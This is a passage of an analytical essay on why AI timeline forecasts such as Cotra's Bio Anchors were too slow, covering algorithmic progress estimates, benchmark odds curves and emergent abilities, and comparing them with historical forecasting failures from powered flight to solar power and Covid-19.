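Alexander revisited the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). He thinks that Cotra was right that compute would drive progress, which many of her critics had doubted, but that her date was about twenty years too late. He is judging the date from current trends, since the 2050s are still a long way off.

To find the error, Alexander used John Crox's 2025 comparison of Epoch AI's measurements with the assumptions in Tom Davidson's later version of Cotra's model. He concludes that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of compute but ignored the growing length of training runs. Their worst error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year when the measured rate was about 200%.

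A 30% gain multiplies effective compute by 1.3 each year, and a 200% gain by 3. Physical compute was growing 3.6-fold a year, so with the 200% gain, effective compute was growing about 10.7-fold (the factors are rounded). To see how much the growth rate matters, suppose that general AI needs 10¹² times the effective compute of 2020, a number invented for illustration. The waiting time in years is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

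| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to cover a factor of 10¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rates | 3.6 × 3.0, or about 10.7 | 12 |
| Measured compute, Cotra's algorithmic progress | 3.6 × 1.3, or about 4.7 | 18 |
| Total growth assumed in Davidson's model | about 2.5 | 30 |

Correcting algorithmic progress alone shortens the forecast by six years in this example, much less than the twenty years Alexander wanted to explain. The last row uses a figure from Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025). If algorithms contributed a factor of 1.3 to Davidson's 2.5, physical compute grew only about 1.9-fold a year in his model, roughly half the measured rate. If so, Alexander judged the other inputs too favorably, at least for Davidson's version.

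When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into the model, its date for automating the whole economy moved from 2040 to late 2034. He also raised the estimate of how much AI research 2024 systems could already do, which moved the date to late 2028. The model's starting point was therefore probably too low as well, though nobody has a good way to measure what share of research a system can do. Crox's final scenarios range from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030. The central scenario gives 2027 or 2028, even though it allows for slower growth as training runs become too expensive.

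### Where the 30% came from

Cotra took her estimate mainly from a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition networks from 2012 to 2019, stopping each when it did as well as the 2012 ImageNet network. The newest needed about 44 times less compute than the 2012 network. Across the six, the compute needed halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year.

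Cotra then lowered the rate because Hernandez and Brown had studied a narrow task with a clear score that many researchers were trying to improve. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so researchers could not work directly on reducing the compute needed to train one, and it might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. A summary posted with her *Draft report on AI timelines* gives her halving time as two to three years, equivalent to an efficiency gain of 26 to 41% a year. She also limited the total gain from better algorithms to between tenfold and 100,000-fold. At a threefold gain each year, even the higher limit would be reached in about ten and a half years.

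On a logarithmic scale, the study accounts for about two thirds of the gap between 30% and 200%, and her adjustment accounts for the rest. Alexander explains the study's share by saying that matching a 2012 network had become an easy task by 2019, with most of the good ideas already taken, while the frontier had much more room for improvement.

The adjustment moved the date in the more respectable direction, which fits the idea that researchers feared looking foolish. But Cotra published her reasons, said she had done "very little research" on the subject, and expected many readers to change the figure. The only other systematic study she knew of, from 2013, mostly concerned other kinds of software.

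### What better data would have given her

Later evidence hasn't produced a precise figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves every six to eight months, a gain of about three to four times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated a gain of 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. It measured the fall in compute needed to reach a level of ability that someone had already reached. Part of that fall can come from training a small model on a large one's answers, which doesn't help anyone build the large one.

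Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found estimates of algorithmic progress that, including their error margins, range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its own best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. If physical compute also kept growing 3.6-fold a year, the hypothetical factor of 10¹² would take 14 years at a rate of 2 and about 5 years at a rate of 50. Cotra's rate is below 2, but even with today's evidence, a forecaster couldn't use this method to predict a date to within a few years.

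One reason for the spread is that researchers rarely know how much compute a company used. Another is that "algorithmic progress" may be a poor name for what they measure, since Epoch AI attributes much of the gain to better training data. Some improvements also save more compute at larger scale. In one set of experiments, switching from an older kind of network to a transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ operations and by a factor of 26 at thirty times that scale. If this is typical, a study of small networks will underestimate progress in large ones. Multiplying compute by a separate figure for algorithms, as Cotra did, would also be wrong, because the figure for algorithms depends on the amount of compute.

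### One wrong number or the wrong method

Yudkowsky had rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He argued that when general AI arrives depends on how much computing power exists, how fast knowledge of algorithms advances, and how much computing power general AI needs at each level of that knowledge. People can extrapolate the first from a graph, but they don't know the other two, and a predicted date is worthless if even one is unknown.

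Multiplying rough guesses can work well, but only if every guess is roughly right. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, some errors usually cancel, and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of four or five. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* points to signs that some of Cotra's guesses were not roughly right. More than 90% of the calculation in her evolution anchor comes from nematodes, tiny worms whose nervous systems have no obvious bearing on how people became intelligent. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one hardly changes the date. The essay argues that if the highest and lowest anchors are absurd, there is reason to distrust the ones in between too.

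David Schneider-Joseph found a more specific fault, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times worse than the brain, partly by comparing other human inventions with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These comparisons would have given about the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they are weak evidence of how good algorithms were in 2020, even though the rest of the calculation starts from that year.

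The method didn't have to give a late date, however. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, which reran Cotra's code with other assumptions, reports a median of 2030 or earlier for general AI. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports a median of 2036 for transformative AI, using a similar model that replaces the biological anchors with scaling laws. These results are only a limited defense of Cotra's approach, because if reasonable people can get 2030, 2036 or 2053 out of much the same calculation, most of the answer comes from their inputs.

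### Reading a benchmark curve

Todd made a simpler mistake in his forecasts of benchmark scores. He treated a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 12%. He writes that he hadn't fully appreciated that going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

Converting scores to odds shows why. A score of 2% means 2 successes for every 98 failures, or odds of about 0.02. Suppose the odds double every six months, as in the second column below. The third column extends the first six months' gain in a straight line.

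| Time | Odds doubling | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | 2% |
| 6 months | 4% | 4% |
| 1 year | 8% | 6% |
| 2 years | 25% | 10% |
| 3 years | 57% | 14% |

After six months the two forecasts are identical, and after a year they differ by only two percentage points. The straight line would therefore seem accurate for a while, but would later be wrong by more than 40 points. The rule has some basis in how tests work. Benchmark problems vary in difficulty, so a steadily improving model solves few at first, then many of medium difficulty in quick succession, and finally the hardest. Epoch AI uses an S-shaped curve based on the same mathematics to put models tested on different benchmarks on one scale.

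Forecasters can also rely on the S shape too much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix faults in real software. The record at the start was 72%. Some forecasters argued that benchmark scores quickly approach their maximum once they reach the steep part of the curve. The median forecast was 88%, but the result was 81%. On FrontierMath, the rule that odds double every six months would have been too cautious. Starting from 40% at the end of 2025, it would have given about 65% by September 2026, well short of the 94% that Todd reports. He had also expected AI to take longer to move from solving hard problems with known answers to making new discoveries.

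### Loss and sudden abilities

Scaling laws predict a model's loss from the compute used to train it, but forecasters usually want to know what the model will be able to do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists tasks on which small models did no better than chance but models above a certain size did much better. Extrapolating from the small models' scores would not have predicted the jump. Colin Raffel, one of Wei's co-authors, said in *What Would the Chatbot Say?* (Communications of the ACM) that this had happened on "a lot of tasks".

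Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps mostly came from the scoring. Suppose a model adds numbers whose sum has ten digits, and gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. As its accuracy per digit rises from 60% to 80%, 90% and 99%, the share of answers that are entirely correct rises from 0.6% to 11%, 35% and 90%. Someone who counts only perfect answers sees little progress for a long time and then a jump. Schaeffer's team found that most of the reported jumps involved all-or-nothing scoring, and that many became gradual when the researchers gave partial credit.

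Raffel accepted that a smaller model might get partway to a correct answer, but he still thought the abilities were real. A user needs the whole sum to be right. Schaeffer's result does mean that forecasters could have had earlier warning if they had measured this partial progress. For the MATH benchmark, the superforecasters of 2021 mainly had the published scores, which count only correct final answers. They would also have needed a measure of partial progress and a way to predict from it how many problems a model would fully solve.

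Forecasters had no trend to extrapolate for some abilities because nobody had thought to test for them. Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft asked GPT-4, which he says had learned only from text, to write drawing commands for a unicorn, and was astonished when they produced a crude but recognisable one. Such surprises didn't necessarily make people expect further surprises. In the same article, the computer scientist James Hendler said he didn't think there would be "significant surprises" from later models, and Bill Gates had suggested that GPT-5 would not surpass GPT-4.

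### Deciding whether a trend will last

OpenAI's 2018 chart of the growth in training compute, *AI and Compute*, persuaded some people that progress would soon stop, bringing another AI winter unless general AI arrived before 2025. GPT-3 cost perhaps $5 million to train in 2020. At the chart's rate of doubling every 3.4 months, five more years of growth would have multiplied the cost by about 200,000, to $1 trillion. Falling chip prices might have brought that down to $100–230 billion, still far more than any company would pay for one model.

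The arithmetic was sound, but it assumed too steep a trend. Later estimates put the doubling time at roughly six to ten months. By Crox's figures, spending on training grew about 2.5-fold each year, which would take $5 million in 2020 to about $490 million in 2025. He also cites Epoch AI's estimate of $400 million for GPT-4.5. Compute was also more useful than the first scaling laws for language models had suggested. DeepMind researchers showed in 2022 that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text, and could get better results with the same compute. Even if the 2018 trend had been real, its end would not necessarily have led to an AI winter, because spending can grow more slowly without collapsing.

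Todd made the opposite mistake in early 2025, when he doubted that the faster trend since 2024 would last. He often put his forecasts halfway between that trend and the earlier one. The faster trend continued, so those forecasts were too low.

Todd had good grounds for what he did. A few months of fast progress may be chance or the effect of a single invention. Epoch AI dates the acceleration on its index to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to that October, so Todd had between five and eleven months of evidence when he published his essay in March 2025. Companies had only just begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, and could increase that spending quickly only until it took up much of their computing power. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that this growth could last only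 one or two years. Forecasters who had distrusted the steep compute trend of 2018 had also turned out to be right.

If two trends seem equally likely to continue, a central estimate between them is sensible, even though it will be too low if the faster one continues. But the range around that estimate should include the faster trend. Todd reports that three of his formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges and that the two that fell outside were both much too slow. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both his practice of estimating halfway between trends and his reading of benchmark curves, and he says his forecasts then improved.

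Even forecasters who adopted the newer trend sometimes underestimated the pace of progress. By METR's disputed estimate, the pace of Anthropic's progress roughly doubled again after October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, at or below the bottom of METR's range. Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

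## Comparison with other forecasting failures

If fear for reputation, misread mathematics and cautious extrapolation cause bad forecasts, they should also appear in other fields where events surprised experts. In *Hazards of Prophecy*, the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke (1962) sorted a collection of such surprises into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, forecasters have the relevant facts but can't see that they point to an unavoidable conclusion. In a failure of imagination, forecasters reason correctly from the known facts, but the decisive one hasn't been discovered yet, and they don't allow that it might exist.

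### An argument against flying

In 1901 the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in *Is the Airship Coming?* that large flying machines were at a hopeless disadvantage to small ones. Doubling a machine's dimensions multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so each square foot of wing has to hold up twice as much weight. Newcomb concluded that the first successful flying machine would carry nothing heavier than an insect, and that carrying a man would take "some new metal or some new force".

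Newcomb's geometry was right, but lift also grows with the square of the speed, so the larger machine can support itself by flying about 41% faster. Experiments had also produced evidence against him. In 1896 Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, had flown a steam-powered model weighing about 25 pounds for over half a mile. Langley wrote in the magazine that later printed Newcomb's article that he had demonstrated "the practicability of mechanical flight" (excerpted by the Library of America, 2013). Otto Lilienthal in Germany and Octave Chanute's team in the United States had flown gliders with a person on board. In October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew, Newcomb was still asking how a pilot could ever land (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts*, 2024).

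Clarke called this a failure of nerve, because the means of flight were already available. He overstated how unanimous scientists were, since Langley was a prominent scientist. But Newcomb, like several later critics of neural networks, combined correct mathematics with a doubtful assumption and presented the result as a limit on what anyone could build. He was also an outsider to the subject, as many critics of language models were.

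Langley's models and the gliders were much better evidence for flight than anything supporters of neural networks could show before 2012. The Wrights also understood lift and control well from their own experiments, whereas deep learning succeeded before anyone could explain why it generalised. Even with that understanding, the Wrights could not predict when people would fly. Wilbur later confessed that in 1901 he had told his brother that men would not fly for fifty years.

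### Moonshine

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a scientific meeting that anyone who thought people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was "talking moonshine". *Nuclear Fission*, by Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), places the remark in a public debate that was already thirty years old. Newspapers tended to drop his qualification. The Otago Daily Times' *Splitting of the Atom* (1933) carried the headline "A theory exploded".

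Rutherford had good figures. His laboratory had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them, but only about one proton in 100 million hit a nucleus, and each hit released about 17 million electronvolts. If every proton needed a million electronvolts, the experiment used about six million times as much energy as it released. The physics blog Backreaction (2011) calls his remark perfectly reasonable in context.

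The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then a refugee in London, thought of a way round the problem. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. If some element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, one reaction would cause two, then four, and after 80 doublings there would be enough neutrons to split every atom in half a kilogram of uranium. But Szilard knew of no element that behaved like this. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists thought his scheme unworkable, which it was in the forms he was then considering, and suspected he had patented it to make money.

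In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium, the fact Rutherford had lacked. Badash and colleagues argue that this surprised physicists because forty years of experiments had only removed small pieces from atoms, and even the optimists had been hoping to improve known processes. Rutherford's error was therefore a failure of imagination, but a mild one, since he said in 1936 that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities".

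Enrico Fermi had less excuse in early 1939. When Szilard urged him to keep work on fission secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" He later explained that a chain reaction was only a "remote possibility", by which he meant about 10%. Szilard recalled that both of them wanted to be conservative. Weart quotes him as saying that Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions. In the debate about AI, being cautious can likewise mean avoiding exaggeration or avoiding being caught unprepared.

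*Don't Worry—It Can't Happen* (Harrington, 1940), published in Scientific American that May, described a French experiment with uranium in water, in which the chain reaction ran down "like an unwound clock". Whether a chain reaction dies out or grows depends on the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. If the average is 0.9, a thousand neutrons dwindle to about 120 after twenty generations, but if it is 1.1, they multiply to about 6,700. Ordinary water absorbs so many neutrons that the average stayed below one. Fermi's team used very pure graphite instead of water and achieved a self-sustaining reaction in December 1942.

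The French team had warned that its result might apply only to its own experiment, but Harrington reported that most scientists thought it was probably true in general. In *Don't Worry*, on aleph.se, the researcher Anders Sandberg compares this with arguments that AI will stay safe because it is too unreliable to improve itself. He points out that evidence from one set of conditions is weak if engineers can change those conditions. The same objection applies to the critics who drew general conclusions from GPT-3's mistakes.

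However, Harrington's readers couldn't have known better. In the spring of 1940, physicists in Britain and the United States found that graphite would work and that a bomb was feasible, but they kept both results secret. By contrast, OpenAI published its scaling graphs for GPT-3, so people who doubted AI in 2020 can't blame secrecy.

### A bigger rocket

The closest parallel to scaling in Clarke's collection is the intercontinental missile. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, told a Senate committee that a rocket able to carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles would be impossible for many years. Anyone who knew the bomb weighed five tons could calculate that the rocket would have to weigh about 200 tons, compared with 14 for the German V-2. By Clarke's account, the Pentagon virtually gave up long-range rockets for almost five years, while the Soviet Union built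 the larger rocket and used it to win the race into space.

OpenAI did something similar when it enlarged a design that others already had. The price was less of an obstacle than it seemed. In 2020 *The Scaling Hypothesis* estimated that a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3 would cost at most about a hundredth as much as the Manhattan Project. But engineers could calculate how far a 200-ton rocket would fly, and there was no such method for predicting what a larger language model would be able to do.

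### Solar power

In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar panels. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The Economist reported in 2024 that the world had passed that figure in 2016 and had 1,419 gigawatts by the end of 2023. The agency's projection implied growth of about 12% a year, but actual growth through 2023 averaged about 34%.

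For years, the IEA projected in its annual reports that yearly solar installations would level off, but they kept rising. The agency says that its main scenario works out what would follow from existing or announced policies and is not a forecast. But public data showed that, since the 1970s, the price of panels had fallen by roughly a fifth each time the total number produced doubled.

Greenpeace came closer with a 2009 scenario of 921 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2030, though that was still much too low. Both Greenpeace and the AI companies did better than most neutral experts, even though people expected the companies to exaggerate and might have expected the same of Greenpeace, which campaigned for solar power.

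The solar forecasts most resemble Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress, because in both cases the forecasters expected growth to continue but chose too low a rate. No theory ruled out the growth of solar power, and a higher projection would hardly have made an energy analyst look like a crank. People can therefore badly underestimate compound growth even without a contrary theory or a risk to their reputation. Solar forecasters also had an easier task than AI forecasters, since they knew what each new panel would do.

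### The Queen's question

During a visit to the London School of Economics in November 2008, Queen Elizabeth II asked why nobody had noticed the financial crisis coming. The British Academy answered the following July in a letter signed by the economist Tim Besley and the historian Peter Hennessy. They wrote that many people had foreseen a crisis, but nobody had foreseen its exact form, timing and ferocity. They blamed "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people" to understand the risks to the system as a whole, while each bank and regulator looked after its own part.

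In Clarke's terms this was closer to a failure of nerve, because figures for debt and house prices were public. Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, had described much of the mechanism in a paper he presented to a meeting of central bankers in 2005. He argued that fund managers' pay encouraged them to take risks that rarely went wrong but were disastrous when they did, and that banks might stop lending to one another if they doubted each other's soundness. The economist Lawrence Summers told the meeting that the paper's basic premise was "largely misguided".

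As in economics before the 2008 financial crisis, knowledge in AI research was divided between specialities, and some of the people who turned out to be right were scorned. But economists failed to foresee the end of a comfortable trend, whereas AI forecasters did not expect a surprising one to continue. As a result, someone who had learned from 2008 to distrust rising curves would have been more likely to underestimate AI.

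### The first weeks of Covid-19

On 14 January 2020 the World Health Organization relayed a preliminary Chinese finding of no clear evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people, though one of its own experts said the same day that limited spread was possible. Three days later, researchers at Imperial College London published an estimate of the outbreak's size. About 3,300 of the 19 million people served by Wuhan's airport flew abroad each day, and an infected person had about ten days to travel before doctors detected the illness. The chance of any one case turning up abroad was therefore about 1 in 580. Doctors outside China had already found three cases, which implied about 1,700 infections in Wuhan, compared with an official count of about 40.

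People in Wuhan had reason to fear speaking up, because police had reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning his colleagues. Forecasters elsewhere faced no such threat, but many still underestimated the epidemic. Scott Alexander pointed out in April that on 20 February superforecasters had given a 3% chance that the world would have more than 200,000 confirmed cases a month later. It had about 234,000. Most of the 76,000 cases confirmed by 20 February were in China, where growth had slowed, so the worldwide total obscured the faster growth elsewhere. Outside China, cases grew from about 1,000 to about 150,000 in the next month, doubling roughly every four days.

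A low benchmark score can conceal rapid progress, much as a low case count can conceal a fast-growing epidemic. But epidemiologists have a good theory of how infections spread and know that an epidemic must eventually run out of people to infect, while AI forecasters have no equally good theory of where AI progress will level off.

### Experts who expected too much

Clarke concluded that people will achieve anything theoretically possible if they want it enough, whatever the technical difficulties. Fusion power, which would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei, is some evidence against this. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would control fusion within two decades. In January 1958 John Cockcroft, who had helped to split lithium in Rutherford's laboratory, said he was 90% certain that a British machine called Zeta had achieved fusion by heating gas.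 The claim proved wrong within months. In 2022 an American laser experiment finally got more energy out of fusion than the laser put in, but no fusion plant yet supplies electricity.

Fusion researchers knew that fusion worked, since it powers the Sun. For decades they also made impressive progress on a measure that combines a plasma's temperature, density and confinement time. That progress slowed as the next machines became enormously expensive. AI companies also need larger and larger machines, but they can sell what each one produces, whereas an unfinished fusion reactor brings in no revenue.

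In 1982 the Japanese government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year, roughly $400 million AI effort to build computers that would reason by logic and converse in ordinary language. The American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in 1983 that the United States might fall behind. The project trained many researchers and built working machines, but by the time it ended in 1992 it had not reached its most ambitious goals, and ordinary commercial chips had overtaken much of its special hardware. Its planners correctly expected computers to become much more powerful but chose the wrong method for using that power. People who remembered the project had a reason to be wary of later expensive projects that relied on a single approach to AI.

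### What the cases have in common

| Case | Was the trend public? | Did accepted theory seem to forbid it? | Did speaking up carry a cost? | What did the successful forecasters use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | Partly: models and gliders had flown | Newcomb thought so | Ridicule | Mechanism |
| Nuclear energy | No, and key results were secret by 1940 | Not in principle, but known reactions used more energy than they released | Suspicion of Szilard's motives | Mechanism |
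| Solar power | Yes | No | Little | Trend |
| 2008 crisis | Yes: debt and house prices | Many economists believed that markets spread risk safely | Some scorn | Mostly mechanism |
| Covid-19 | Partly: official counts hid it at first | No | Severe in Wuhan, little elsewhere | Both |
| Fusion (too optimistic) | Yes, until it slowed | No | Little for doubters | Doubters pointed to unsolved engineering problems |
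| Fifth Generation (too optimistic) | Yes, for hardware | No | Little for doubters | Doubters distrusted the method |
| AI | Partly by 2018, clearly by 2020 | Many people thought so | Yes in the 2000s, much less after ChatGPT | Mostly trend |

No single cause appears in every row. The cases weaken the idea that people underestimated AI progress because of a special culture of denial, since the IEA's analysts and the superforecasters of February 2020 made similar errors without one. Trends are not always the better guide, because a trend would have misled people about fusion, and a forecaster in 1933 had no trend in nuclear energy to follow.

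These cases also don't show how often experts are wrong, because people remember them for how wrong the experts were. If experts reject a thousand proposals and are mistaken about ten, an author can fill a chapter with those ten even though the experts were right 99% of the time. In the article where he dismissed flying machines, Newcomb also mocked a Congress-funded attempt to make rain in Texas by setting off explosives. Hardly anyone quotes that passage, although he was right.

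Clarke was very good at explaining why other people had expected too little, but he expected too much in his own forecasts. Future and Cosmos (2014), a personal blog, checked what he had predicted in 1999 for the years up to 2014 and found that almost none of it had happened, except the arrival at Saturn of a space probe that was already on its way when he made the predictions. He had expected a probe to find life on Jupiter's moon Europa in 2011 and construction of an orbiting Hilton hotel to begin in 2014.

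### How accurate forecasts usually are

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, avoided the problem of selection by collecting forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he followed 284 experts on politics and economics for about two decades. On average they did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent change would continue. Experts who relied on one big idea, whom he called hedgehogs, did worse than foxes, who drew on many. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialities.

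Tetlock's finding that simple rules outperformed experts fits AI after 2018, when extending measured trends would have beaten many experts' opinions. His finding that hedgehogs forecast worse than foxes fits less well. The hedgehogs included people who insisted that language models could never understand anything, but also people who thought compute mattered more than everything else, and the second group did better than most foxes. Tetlock allowed that hedgehogs occasionally succeed spectacularly.

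Philip Tetlock identified the superforecasters, a group of unusually accurate forecasters, in a tournament that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Most of its questions were about world politics and came due within a year or so. Good forecasters often start from how frequently similar events have happened and adjust from there, which works well when little changes. This habit may explain why superforecasters' predictions were too slow for both Covid-19 and AI, where the past frequency of an event was a poor guide to a quantity that kept doubling.

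Studies of technology forecasts have not found a general bias towards pessimism. In 2002 Richard Albright assessed a hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. Fewer than half had arrived on time, so the usual error was to expect too much. For computers and communications, however, about 80% of the forecasts were right. Shannon Fye and colleagues reported in 2013 that technology forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. Quantitative methods predicted the timing of events better than expert opinion did, and short-range forecasts were better than long-range ones.

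Forecasts of energy technology are an exception and more closely resemble those of AI. In 2021 Jing Meng and colleagues compared past cost forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Statistical models that extended earlier trends came closer than experts, but in almost every case both underestimated how far costs would fall.
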